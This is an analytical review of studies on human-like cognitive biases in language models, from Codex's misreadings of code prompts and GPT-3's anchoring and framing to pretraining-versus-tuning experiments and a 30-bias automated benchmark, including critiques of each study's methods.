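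An accuracy score would have shown only that Codex fails on long lists. Attribute substitution led to a more specific prediction, that the program would drop conditions. Dropping a condition from an "all of" list can only widen the set of files that qualify, so the prediction also implied that the program would delete too many files rather than too few. Someone testing a newer model could put a file that imports just one of the packages in a practice folder and check whether the generated program deletes it.

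The bias did not determine every detail. A question about only the last package would also have been easier, so Jones and Steinhardt had to use their own judgment to choose "first" and "any".

### When it is reasonable to expect the common answer

One defense of Codex is that a good guesser should favor what is common. The philosophical argument for this comes from a dispute about another study, *Mind the Biases* (Lin and Ng, 2023), which looked for availability bias in BERT, a language model much smaller than GPT-3. Lin and Ng trained BERT to read a sentence about two drugs and choose one of five labels. Four labels are for different kinds of statement about an interaction between the drugs, and the fifth, Negative, means that the sentence describes no interaction. In the data, 85.2% of the drug pairs were Negative.

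Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms in 100 sentences with "N/A" and had BERT label the resulting sentences. They argued that an unbiased model could only guess at random, choosing each label 20% of the time. Their bias score is how far a label's share is from 20%. After training on all 25,296 examples, BERT labeled 72% of the altered sentences Negative, a bias score of 52 points.

Thorstad rejects the 20% standard. In Bayesian reasoning, a person combines prior knowledge with new evidence, and falls back on prior knowledge when the evidence is missing. BERT had learned that most pairs of drugs in its data do not interact, so its prediction that an unknown pair does not interact was reasonable. Thorstad adds that BERT relied on this knowledge too little, if anything, since 72% is below 85.2%. He also points out that the 20% depends on the number of labels, which is arbitrary. If Lin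 and Ng had merged the four interaction labels into one, an "unbiased" model would have had to choose Negative 50% of the time.

The point about labels seems to refute the 20% standard. Some of Thorstad's details are less reliable. He names the model as GPT-3, but Lin and Ng tested BERT. He also writes that the bias grew with the amount of training, but in their results the score for Negative fell from 77.7 points after 100 examples to 39.7 after 1,000, then rose again. After 100 examples, BERT labeled nearly 98% of the emptied sentences Negative, well above the 85.2% in the data, so it relied too much on the common label by Thorstad's own standard.

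His reply does not apply to another of their results. Lin and Ng trained BERT on 2,000 examples of each label, so the training data gave no reason to expect Negative more often than any other label. For three of the four interaction labels, BERT's most common mistake on real sentences was still to predict Negative. Lin and Ng suspect that this is because Negative sentences vary more than the others.

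Thorstad does not discuss the requests to square a sum, but his reasoning extends to them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user wants the usual program are

odds after reading the request = odds beforehand × (chance of this wording if the user wants the usual program / chance of this wording if the user wants the reverse)

Suppose that programmers want a sum of squares ten times as often as the square of a sum, that one in a hundred of those who want a sum of squares mistakenly asks for the sum to be squared, and that everyone who wants the square of a sum asks for it correctly. The odds that a request to "square the sum" comes from someone who wants a sum of squares are then 10 × 1/100, or one to ten. A sum of squares would be the better guess only if more than one in ten of the programmers who wanted it got the wording wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that the defense works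 only if users make this mistake often. The defense would be a good one if a user supplied only the name `square_sum`, with no description, because both readings fit the name and only experience could decide between them.

Following a contradictory name is less clearly an error. When the name appears above the description, somebody might have changed the function and forgotten to update the comment, so trusting the name could be sensible. But an instruction to write a function that computes a sum and is called `product_plus_2` is unambiguous, because "called" specifies only the name. Codex should therefore have followed the name less often when the instruction was explicit, but it did so in 80% of the explicit instructions, compared with 52% of the ambiguous files.

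The defense fails for the deletions. "All of" states the condition explicitly, and no fact about typical programs could make it mean "any of". Wrongly deleting a file is also worse than wrongly keeping one, because a kept file is easy to delete later but a deleted file may be lost for good. A careful programmer would therefore want to be very sure of a looser reading before acting on it. Thorstad's defense of anchoring, that models may presume the code in their prompt to be relevant, doesn't apply here either, because these prompts contained no misleading code.

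### Later tests with misleading names

Researchers have since studied names in far more detail than the order of operations. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed the functions and variables in programs without changing what the programs do. The new names were either neutral placeholders, such as `func0` and `var0`, or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. In one test, models had to complete HumanEval solutions from the signature and opening lines, without the English description. The table gives the percentage of solutions that passed.

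| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The placeholders serve as the neutral names that the Codex experiment lacked. Replacing the original names with placeholders had little effect on the models' scores, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better without the original names. Misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 percentage points, so most of that drop came from what those names meant.

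Shen and colleagues also checked whether the errors tended to follow the meaning of the borrowed names. They showed each model a renamed program with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program that had supplied the names. GPT-3.5-turbo picked the right description 93% of the time with the original names and 52% with misleading ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other three models fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79%. In one completion task, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a program for the average distance of numbers from their mean, renamed `even_odd_count`. It counted the even and odd numbers, although the existing line computed a mean. This is a single case, but it is the same error as writing a product plus two when asked for a sum.

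Shen and colleagues also asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in cases where the nearby code settled the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three points, sometimes upwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Names seem to mislead models mainly when the other evidence is hard to interpret. When the task was to summarize code, Shen and colleagues warned models that the names might be false and had them replace the names with placeholders before answering, which recovered some of the loss but never all of it.

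They accept that relying on names is often sound, and their completion test gave the models no instruction that conflicted with the names. It is therefore easier to defend these models than Codex on the grounds of frequency, although the opening lines of each program were still evidence against relying on the names.

Predicting a program's output is a stricter test, because the names of its variables and functions normally don't affect the output. Lam and colleagues replaced the names in two collections of programs with placeholders. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average in the collection whose functions were already named `f`, and by 8.2 points in the one with meaningful names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost more than 16 points on the second collection. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing names sharply reduced models' ability to summarize a program's purpose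 but mostly left their predictions of its behavior intact. Summaries are a poor test of bias, since a name is legitimate evidence of what the programmer intended.

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, turning deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. The model kept names that were plausible but wrong. This is a lesser fault than writing the wrong program because the code may still run correctly, but the names can mislead the next reader.

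There is less evidence about familiar solutions. In their bug study, Guo and colleagues showed that models often reproduce a historical mistake that is absent from the prompt, but their prompts contained no instruction that ruled the mistake out. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on squares and sums with a current model. It would take little work to repeat it with more pairs of operations, using only pairs for which the order matters, and to count how often each order occurs in public code.

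## Classic psychology problems put to GPT-3 and later chat models

The Codex experiments adapted human biases to programming tasks. Other researchers gave language models the psychologists' original questions, often changing little more than the numbers. GPT-3 made many of the mistakes that people make, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 made some of them far less often. One objection to both findings is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the experiments.

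### Anchoring and framing in GPT-3

Jones and Steinhardt started from a 1995 experiment in which students read an upper or lower bound on a quantity, called an anchor, and then estimated the quantity. They kept 14 of its 15 questions and set each anchor 20% or 50% above or below the true answer. A typical prompt stated that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. They compared each of GPT-3's estimates with the one it gave without an anchor. The table gives the results in percent.

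| Distance of anchor from the truth | Moved towards anchor | Moved away | No change | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 42.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 32.1 |

Each row covers 28 prompts, from 14 questions with two anchors each. Across both rows, 20 estimates moved towards the anchor, 6 moved away, and 23 of the 56 outputs (41%) were gibberish.

Jones and Steinhardt computed these anchors from the true answers, so the anchors carry information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. Someone who guessed 900 miles and then learned that the river is longer than 1,000 should raise the guess. The table doesn't separate such sensible corrections from changes for the worse. Other anchors gave GPT-3 almost no information, such as the year 2814, which is 50% above the year the telephone was invented.

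Jones and Steinhardt found that the new estimate exactly equaled the anchor 67% of the time, which is a better sign of a fault. A river longer than 1,000 miles, for example, cannot be 1,000 miles long. Repeating the anchor resembles Codex's copying more than a gradual adjustment.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, could not replicate the anchoring result. They reasoned that anchoring requires uncertainty, and that GPT-3 could already answer the usual questions. They therefore had a later version of GPT-3 estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. A line of code above the string set a variable to an unrelated number, either small (10 to 29) or large (71 to 90). Over 840 prompts, the average estimate was 41.5 after a small number and 41.3 after a large one. In three variations, which used two numbers, or other strings and their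 lengths, as anchors, the estimates were one to four symbols lower after large anchors than after small ones.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because Shaki and colleagues' prompts never related the number to the quantity, whereas Jones and Steinhardt stated a true bound on it. Even in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people had to compare the wheel's number with the percentage before they estimated it. Shaki and colleagues' result suggests only that GPT-3's estimates did not move towards a number merely because it appeared in the prompt.

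The evidence for framing is stronger. Jones and Steinhardt varied the disease problem by changing the number of people at risk, from 60 to 6,000, and the fraction that the sure program would save, from one sixth to five sixths. They also swapped the order and labels of the options, so that a tendency to choose option A could not produce an effect. The table shows the percentage of times GPT-3 chose the gamble across 704 prompts, next to the original human result.

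| Fraction saved by the sure program | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, below one half | 11.3 | 60.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3, one half | 21.9 | 46.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3, above one half | 84.4 | 93.8 | 9.4 |
| People, one third | 28 | 78 | 50 |

For fractions below one half, GPT-3's shift between the two wordings is almost as large as people's. In the prompt, "exactly" 200 people will be saved, which rules out more survivors and keeps the wordings equivalent. When the gamble was likely to succeed, GPT-3 usually took it under either wording. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do the same, but the original experiment did not test those odds.

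Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, put the disease problem to chat models. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August, when they added GPT-4. Each model chose opposite programs under the two wordings when first tested, but in August Bard chose the same program under both. Talboy and Fuller report only one answer per wording in each round, so chance could have produced some of these switches. They also began every session by asking the model to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials", and a model that follows this instruction well should make human mistakes.

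The anchor, 95, did not affect any of the three models' answers to Talboy and Fuller's version of the United Nations question. Their scoring shows that a classic question can change meaning when researchers reuse it. They took "the percentage of African countries in the UN" to mean the share of African countries that are members, which is 100%, and counted Bard's answer of 28% as false. But people in the original experiment were asked to estimate the share of UN members that are African, which is 28%.

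### Recalling a puzzle instead of solving it

GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words from books and the internet, where famous puzzles appear many times, usually with their solutions. Test contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test or something very close to it. The model may then look unbiased because it repeats the correct answer, or biased because it repeats the wrong answer reported as most people's.

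Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the largest GPT-3 model 12 classic psychology problems. One describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and the model must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second, as people tend to, though it cannot be more probable than the first. GPT-3 solved six of the 12 problems and made the usual human mistake on the other six. Binz and Schulz describe all 12 answers as human-like, since a person could also give a correct answer, but only the six mistakes are evidence of human-like bias.

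Binz and Schulz then altered several problems. One was a version of the four-card puzzle in which the cards showed A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule was that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 had correctly chosen A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. The order of the cards does not affect the solution, so changing the answer is an error whatever one thinks of the original puzzle. The change also suggests that GPT-3 had recalled the first answer.

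Other alterations make the remembered answer wrong. In one puzzle, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and the question is how likely it is that a cab in an accident was blue. Asked instead about a black cab, GPT-3 answered 20%. Another puzzle says that a bat costs a dollar more than a ball. When Binz and Schulz changed this to say that the bat costs a dollar more than the bat, GPT-3 still gave the ball's price as ten cents, the usual wrong answer to the original. The altered bat question is less informative because it makes no sense and a person might silently correct it.

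A third option is to generate questions in such numbers that few are likely to be in the training data. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles from a recent collection. Its largest version did better than chance, though worse than people. Binz and Schulz also used carefully selected pairs of problems to test for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in such choices, and GPT-3 showed three. For example, it preferred guaranteed outcomes even when the alternative was worth slightly more on average.

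Results for one model may not carry over to another. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) gave seven models a set of tests by Kahneman, Tversky and others, and reported extensive variation in their responses to the same prompts.

### Two hundred new puzzles

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote new puzzles modeled on existing ones and gave 200 of them to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also gave 455 people four randomly selected puzzles each. They based 150 of the puzzles on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, many people say that the cave was half full after 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

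Hagendorff and colleagues counted the tempting but wrong answer separately from other mistakes, so it served as a failure marker. The table gives the results in percent.

| Respondent | Correct | Tempting answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15 | under 5 | over 80 |
| GPT-3 curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
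| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

The three GPT-3 models are in order of size. The smaller two look more accurate than the largest, but nearly all their correct answers came from one type of puzzle, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number in the prompt. A model has to parse a question before it can make the human mistake, and the smaller two could not do that for most of the puzzles. A low bias score can therefore simply mean that the model is weak.

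The other 50 puzzles each contained a false assumption. One asked about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. "Antoni Gaudí" counted as the tempting answer only if the model, asked separately, correctly placed the church in Barcelona. The largest GPT-3 model gave the tempting answer to 72% of these puzzles and identified the false assumption in 18%. ChatGPT-3.5 identified it in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

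It's debatable whether overlooking the false assumption is a mistake. Hagendorff and colleagues note that people usually let small slips pass in conversation, and ask whether models should do the same. A user who misplaces the church probably still wants the architect's name, so the best reply would give it and correct the city. The answer of 30 days to the bat puzzle, however, is clearly wrong.

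The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering, which might explain their success. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by asking for the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. By contrast, telling the largest GPT-3 model to use algebra raised its accuracy from 5% to 28%. Its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but other errors rose from 15% to 43%, offsetting much of that drop.

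Size is also an unlikely explanation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 came from further training of the same davinci-003 model that chose the tempting answer 80% of the time. The remaining explanations are that further training and a broader form of contamination, in which a model that has seen many similar puzzles could answer new ones without any general improvement in its reasoning. The 150 puzzles were new, but they followed a few fixed patterns. With two solved examples in the prompt, davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on one type of puzzle, and it reached the same accuracy on another type with seven. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that this contamination may have happened, but consider it less likely for the false-assumption puzzles, which vary much more.

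### A card problem with two defensible answers

New wording doesn't help if researchers disagree about the correct answer, as they do about the four-card puzzle. In one version, the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The logical choice is to turn over D and 7 to test the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3.

Oaksford and Chater's Bayesian defense of the human choice treats the cards as a sample, and a calculation shows how it works. Suppose that one card in ten has a D and one in five has a 3. The solver gives equal odds to two hypotheses: that every D has a 3 behind it, or that letters and numbers are unrelated. The solver's uncertainty, when the first hypothesis has probability *p*, is

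H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The solver's uncertainty is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the solver is certain. A card's value is the average amount by which turning it over reduces this uncertainty.

Half of all 3s have a D behind them if the rule holds, but only one in ten do if it doesn't. Finding a D behind the 3 would raise the probability of the rule from 1/2 to 5/6, and finding another letter would lower it to about 0.36. Turning over the 3 therefore reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.15 bits, from 1 bit to 0.85. The expected reduction for the 7 is only 0.05 bits, because a D behind it would refute the rule outright but would turn up only about one time in twenty. The expected reduction is 0.61 bits for the D and 0.01 bits for the F, so with these invented numbers the best pair to turn over is D and 3.

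Both answers are therefore defensible, depending on how the solver interprets the question. A researcher can remove much of the ambiguity by stating that the rule applies only to these four cards. But this defense does not justify GPT-3's choice of A and K from the reordered cards. The K, like the F in this example, cannot break the rule, and turning it over gives the solver the least information.

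Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared arbitrary rules with realistic ones, using new problems to avoid contamination. A realistic rule might be that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards showing beer, soda, 25 and 16. Earlier studies had found that far more people choose the correct cards, here beer and 16, when the rule is realistic than when it is arbitrary. Lampinen and colleagues had five models and a group of people choose exactly two cards. Realistic rules helped the people and all five models, although the improvement in two models fell just short of statistical significance.

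The models tended to make different mistakes from people, who often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. The models chose that pair less often and were correct more often, but they also chose cards like the F more often than people did. A test that counted only the human mistake as a failure would have missed many of these errors, which the Bayesian argument doesn't justify. The exact pattern is uncertain, because some models' errors looked more human when Lampinen and colleagues scored the answers differently.

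The same problem affects one of Talboy and Fuller's tests, which described a shy, helpful man called Steve and asked which of five jobs he was likely to have. All three models said librarian. Talboy and Fuller scored this as biased because the prompt didn't say how common each job is, so they considered all five equally likely. But if shy, helpful people are more common among librarians than in the other four jobs, Steve's personality makes librarian the most likely answer under Bayes' rule, even from equal starting odds. This scoring therefore can't show whether the models neglected how few librarians there are.

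### Which stage of training produces the biases

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, and instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests, often using examples people wrote. Either stage could introduce human mistakes.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble worth more on average. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular. The score is the share of answers that choose a target option when the bias cue is present, minus the share when it is absent, so positive scores match the human pattern.

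| Bias | GPT-3: before → after tuning | T5: before → after | Mistral: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, target costs more | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
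| Decoy effect, target costs less | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

Tuning raised the scores in the first three rows for every model, though the change in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

Some of their other results suggest that tuning amplifies biases the models already have. In the decoy test, untuned GPT-3 nearly always chose the last product, so it had little chance to show a bias about price. Untuned Mistral scored 0.03 for the certainty effect, but 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices to show the format, slightly above the tuned version's 0.29. At least in this case, the tendency seems to have been present before tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also found no consistent difference between tuned and untuned models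 in how much content affected their reasoning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the finetuning data between two models. They needed models with public training data and different biases, so they chose OLMo, which its developers had finetuned on the Tulu-2 dataset, and T5, which had a version finetuned on Flan. On valid arguments, the finetuned OLMo had a belief-bias score of −0.32 and the finetuned T5 scored 0.50.

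The researchers first tuned each pretrained model again on its original dataset, OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. They did this three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some starting values, to measure how much scores vary by chance. They then swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, also with three seeds each, and measured 32 biases in all the resulting models and the two original tuned ones. Scores should be similar among models that share a dataset if the biases come from the tuning data, or among models that share a pretrained base if they come from pretraining.

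Four of the 32 biases illustrate the comparison. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

In the first three rows, swapping the tuning data changed the scores little, so they depend mainly on the pretrained base model. The score for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, depends mainly on the tuning data.

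To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well the points group together. For one model, let *a* be its average distance to models in its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average near 1 means tight, separate groups, and an average near 0 means hardly any grouping. Grouping the models by pretrained base gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The base clearly matters more than the tuning data, but even grouping by base is weak, since models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest.

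The random seed also had a large effect on individual scores. T5's in-group bias after tuning on Flan was −0.04 and −0.08 with two seeds and 0.67 with the third. A single test of one tuned model is therefore weak evidence about its whole family.

The design may also overstate the influence of the pretrained base. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a limited set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The T5 models they tuned this way averaged a belief-bias score of only 0.10 on valid arguments, compared with 0.50 for the original tuned T5, so their tuning may have been too light to show its full influence. They partly addressed this concern by finding the same pattern in six fully tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, and swapping them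 cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The results of the two studies are compatible if pretraining gives a model certain tendencies and tuning lets it express them. The bat puzzle suggests that further training can also remove a human-like mistake.

If the biases come from pretraining, that would help explain why a list of human biases helps find failures in models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways pretraining could produce them. Models may copy mistakes that people make in writing, or they may learn the same shortcuts as people for the same reason, because most of what both encounter is believable and a bias towards believable conclusions usually helps. The swap doesn't decide between these explanations, since both could operate during pretraining.

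Some of Shaki and colleagues' other results are hard to explain as GPT-3 copying from examples of people doing the same thing. GPT-3 was more confident in comparing the sizes of two animals when the larger one's name was in capitals, much as people compare sizes faster when the larger animal's name is in larger type.

Neither explanation implies that a model will share every human bias. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero, and 18 of the 32 average scores for OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 fall within that range. Of the rest, nine are in the same direction as the human bias and five are in the opposite direction.

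## Thirty biases and twenty models: writing the tests automatically

Most of the studies so far covered only a few biases, partly because somebody had to write every test. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote one pattern for each of 30 biases and had a model turn the patterns into 30,000 tests, which they ran on 20 models. Model use cost $793.55 in total. This approach covers far more biases, but any flaw in a pattern recurs in all 1,000 tests made from it.

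### From 188 biases to 30,000 tests

Malberg and colleagues started from the Cognitive Bias Codex, a chart of 188 biases. To find the ones that matter most in management, they ranked the biases by how many publications on Google Scholar mention them in a management context. They took the top 30, but replaced five of them with the next five in the ranking. They saw no clear way to test a language model for prejudice, the placebo effect or essentialism, selective perception was too similar to confirmation bias, and the chart listed negativity bias twice.

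They concede that a count of publications is a rough guide to importance. Conservatism, here meaning revising one's beliefs too little after new evidence, came second with 10,600 publications, but many of those probably use the word in its political or accounting sense. The framing effect had only 451. Attribute substitution, one of the four biases in the Codex experiments, did not make the list.

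For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template, which differ in the bias cue and have gaps for the details. They had GPT-4o invent 200 scenarios, covering eight management jobs in each of 25 industries. They read all 200, found at least one implausible scenario in each of three industries, and replaced all the scenarios for those three. GPT-4o then filled the gaps to suit each scenario, and a program supplied any numbers that had to be random. They generated five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, 30,000 in total.

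In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control version offers 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds only a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The program chose the 87, but the model isn't told this, so it could take the number as a hint.

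Each tested model answered the two versions separately and could reason freely before choosing. A fresh copy of the model then read the answer and extracted the chosen option. A random half of the tests listed the options in reverse order.

Malberg and colleagues checked 300 tests by hand, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. They also used software to check the tests for seven biases whose templates had gaps with strict instructions, such as to include no numbers. GPT-4o followed the instructions in every test for four of these biases and in 96.7%, 98.4% and 99.6% of tests for the other three. These checks show that GPT-4o filled in the templates properly, but not that each template measures the bias it is named after.

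### From two answers to a score

Malberg and colleagues score each pair of answers with one formula:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ is the treatment answer. The reference points y₁ and y₂ depend on the bias, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction of the human bias. Some tests use the percentage scale and others use a seven-point scale.

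For the budget test, suppose both reference points are 90%, the option nearest to the anchor. If a model chose 30% without the anchor and 60% with it, its distance from 90% fell from 60 to 30 percentage points. With k = 1, the score is (60 − 30)/60, or 0.5.

The score depends heavily on where the answers fall on the scale. A move from 0% to 30% scores 0.33 and a move from 60% to 90% scores 1, though both are the same size as the move from 30% to 60%. A single step from 80% to 90% also scores 1, the maximum. The signed bias score, which divides by the length of the scale, would be 0.3 for each of the three 30-point moves and 0.1 for the single step.

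As a baseline, Malberg and colleagues added a program that picks options at random. Its scores average about zero for each bias, which they take as a sign that the formula is fair. But when they ignore the direction of each shift and average the absolute scores, the random program gets 0.54, while the 20 models get between 0.32 and 0.41. The absolute score therefore measures inconsistency of any kind, and they use it to compare how biased the models are overall.

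### The strongest and weakest biases

The table gives average scores for seven of the strongest biases, with an example of a low-scoring and a high-scoring model for each.

| Bias | What counts as the bias | Average | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Being confident in a plan but wanting more information | 0.54 | Llama 3.2 3B, 0.29 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.70 |
| In-group bias | Giving a reward to a member of one's own group | 0.41 | GPT-4o, 0.00 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 |
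| Survivorship bias | Rating a trait as more important after seeing only the successes | 0.41 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, −0.01 | Llama 3.1 405B, 0.82 |
| Framing effect | Rating a result higher when its description is positive | 0.41 | Llama 3.2 1B, 0.10 | Yi-Large, 0.53 |
| Anchoring | Moving towards a number in the question | 0.39 | WizardLM-2 7B, −0.05 | Claude 3 Haiku, 0.67 |
| Loss aversion | Preferring a sure gain to a gamble that could lose | 0.33 | Claude 3 Haiku, 0.00 | WizardLM-2 8x22B, 0.73 |
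| Bandwagon effect | Siding with the majority opinion | 0.33 | Mistral Small, 0.01 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.80 |

At the other end, two biases had strongly negative average scores. People tend to prefer what they already have (status quo bias), and to sell investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost it (the disposition effect). The models tended to do the opposite. GPT-4o scored −0.43 on status quo bias and −0.84 on the disposition effect. Always choosing the alternative because it is the alternative is no more rational than always keeping the status quo, so testing for the human bias revealed a real sensitivity, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Selling the losing investment is easier to defend, since it can lower a tax bill.

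The weakest positive scores included the endowment effect, which is asking more to give something up than one would pay to get it.

Some of the strongest results may not be errors. In the original research on information bias, doctors gave hypothetical patients tests that could not change the treatment. Malberg and colleagues use a simpler setup, in which the control version asks how confident the model is in a plan and the treatment version asks whether it needs more information. That information could matter, so a sensible manager can be fairly confident in a plan and still want to know more.

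The survivorship test has a similar problem. The control version gives figures showing that 90% to 95% of both good and bad cases have a trait, so the trait is nearly useless for telling them apart. The treatment version leaves out the figure for the bad cases. This removes evidence that the trait is unimportant, so the model has a reason to consider it more important.

The loss aversion test contains an arithmetic slip. The model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with even odds of winning λ*a* or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues write that the gamble is worth more on average, but its average value is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5, the gamble averages 0.75*a*, so a model that takes the sure gain has made the better choice.

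The framing result is much sounder. One version might report that 80% of projects succeeded and the other that 20% failed. Both state the same fact, so no difference in information can justify a different rating. The models' scores were also closer together than for in-group bias, with nearly all between 0.35 and 0.53.

### What 600 comparisons can establish

Malberg and colleagues report evidence of all 30 biases "in at least some of the 20 LLMs". Testing 30 biases in 20 models gives 600 average scores, and some would look like biases by chance alone.

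Suppose that no model had any bias, and that a researcher counted a bias as present whenever a model's score was high enough to occur by chance only one time in 40. With 20 models, the probability of at least one such score for a given bias is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. On average, the researcher would wrongly find about 12 of the 30 biases in at least one model.

The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 600 comparisons, a score would have to be about 3.9 standard errors from zero to pass. Each score averages 1,000 tests from 200 scenarios. Even if the five tests from each scenario were copies of one another, and individual results varied as widely as the formula allows, the standard error would be only about 0.07, so any average above 0.28 would pass.

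At least 14 of the biases exceed that threshold in at least one model, and chance can't explain these results. They include the seven in the table and mental accounting (treating equal sums of money differently depending on their label), on which GPT-4o scored 0.74. The claim about all 30 is weaker for biases near the bottom of the ranking, where a score of 0.05 or 0.1 in one model out of 20 may be due to chance.

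Passing such a test shows only that the difference between the two templates affected the answers. All 1,000 tests of a bias share one pair of templates, so repeating them reduces the effect of chance but not of an awkward phrase or a questionable design. Finding a bias in "some models" also does little to predict whether a particular model has it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85 on in-group bias, while GPT-4o scored 0.00.

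### Do larger models and longer prompts help?

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates by hand, and a program filled in names and numbers from prepared lists. They collected 2.8 million answers.

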